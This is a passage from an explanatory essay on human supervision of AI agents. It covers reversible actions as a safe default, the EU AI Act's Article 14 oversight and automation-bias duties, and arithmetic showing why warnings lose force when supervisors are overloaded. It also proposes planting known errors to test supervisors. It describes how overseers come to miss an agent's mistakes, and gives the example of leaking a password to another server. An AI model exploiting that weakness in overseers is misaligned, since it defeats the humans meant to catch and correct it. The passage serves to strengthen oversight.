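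An even safer default is to make the action reversible, for instance by having the agent work on a copy of the files. This reduces L, the loss from a missed mistake, however tired the supervisor is. It doesn't help with actions nobody can undo, such as sending a password to someone else's server.

These arguments rest on arithmetic rather than experiments with busy people. Still, the remedies they support require fewer assumptions about psychology than the others, because part of their effect doesn't depend on the supervisor.

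### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, and requires providers to enable supervisors to remain aware that they may be prone to it.

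These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

None of the experiments described here shows that awareness helps a supervisor under load. Even without load, warnings had mixed results, and Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite knowing it could make mistakes.

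The checking rule may explain why load would make awareness less effective. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile under time pressure if the chance of a mistake was above 7.5%, but under time pressure and overload together only if it was above 12%. A warning that raises someone's estimate from 5% to 10% would therefore restore checking in the first case but not in the second. Where mistakes are rare, an accurate warning can't raise the estimate much. A supervisor who learns that one command in 1,000 is dangerous has little reason to read the next one unless the possible damage is very large.

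Awareness might still be useful together with the other abilities Article 14 lists. Someone who knows they tend to click through requests could ask for a filter or a lighter workload, if their employer allows it. But a provider could plausibly claim to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision. A better test would be to plant known errors in supervisors' ordinary work, on both busy and quiet days, and record how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
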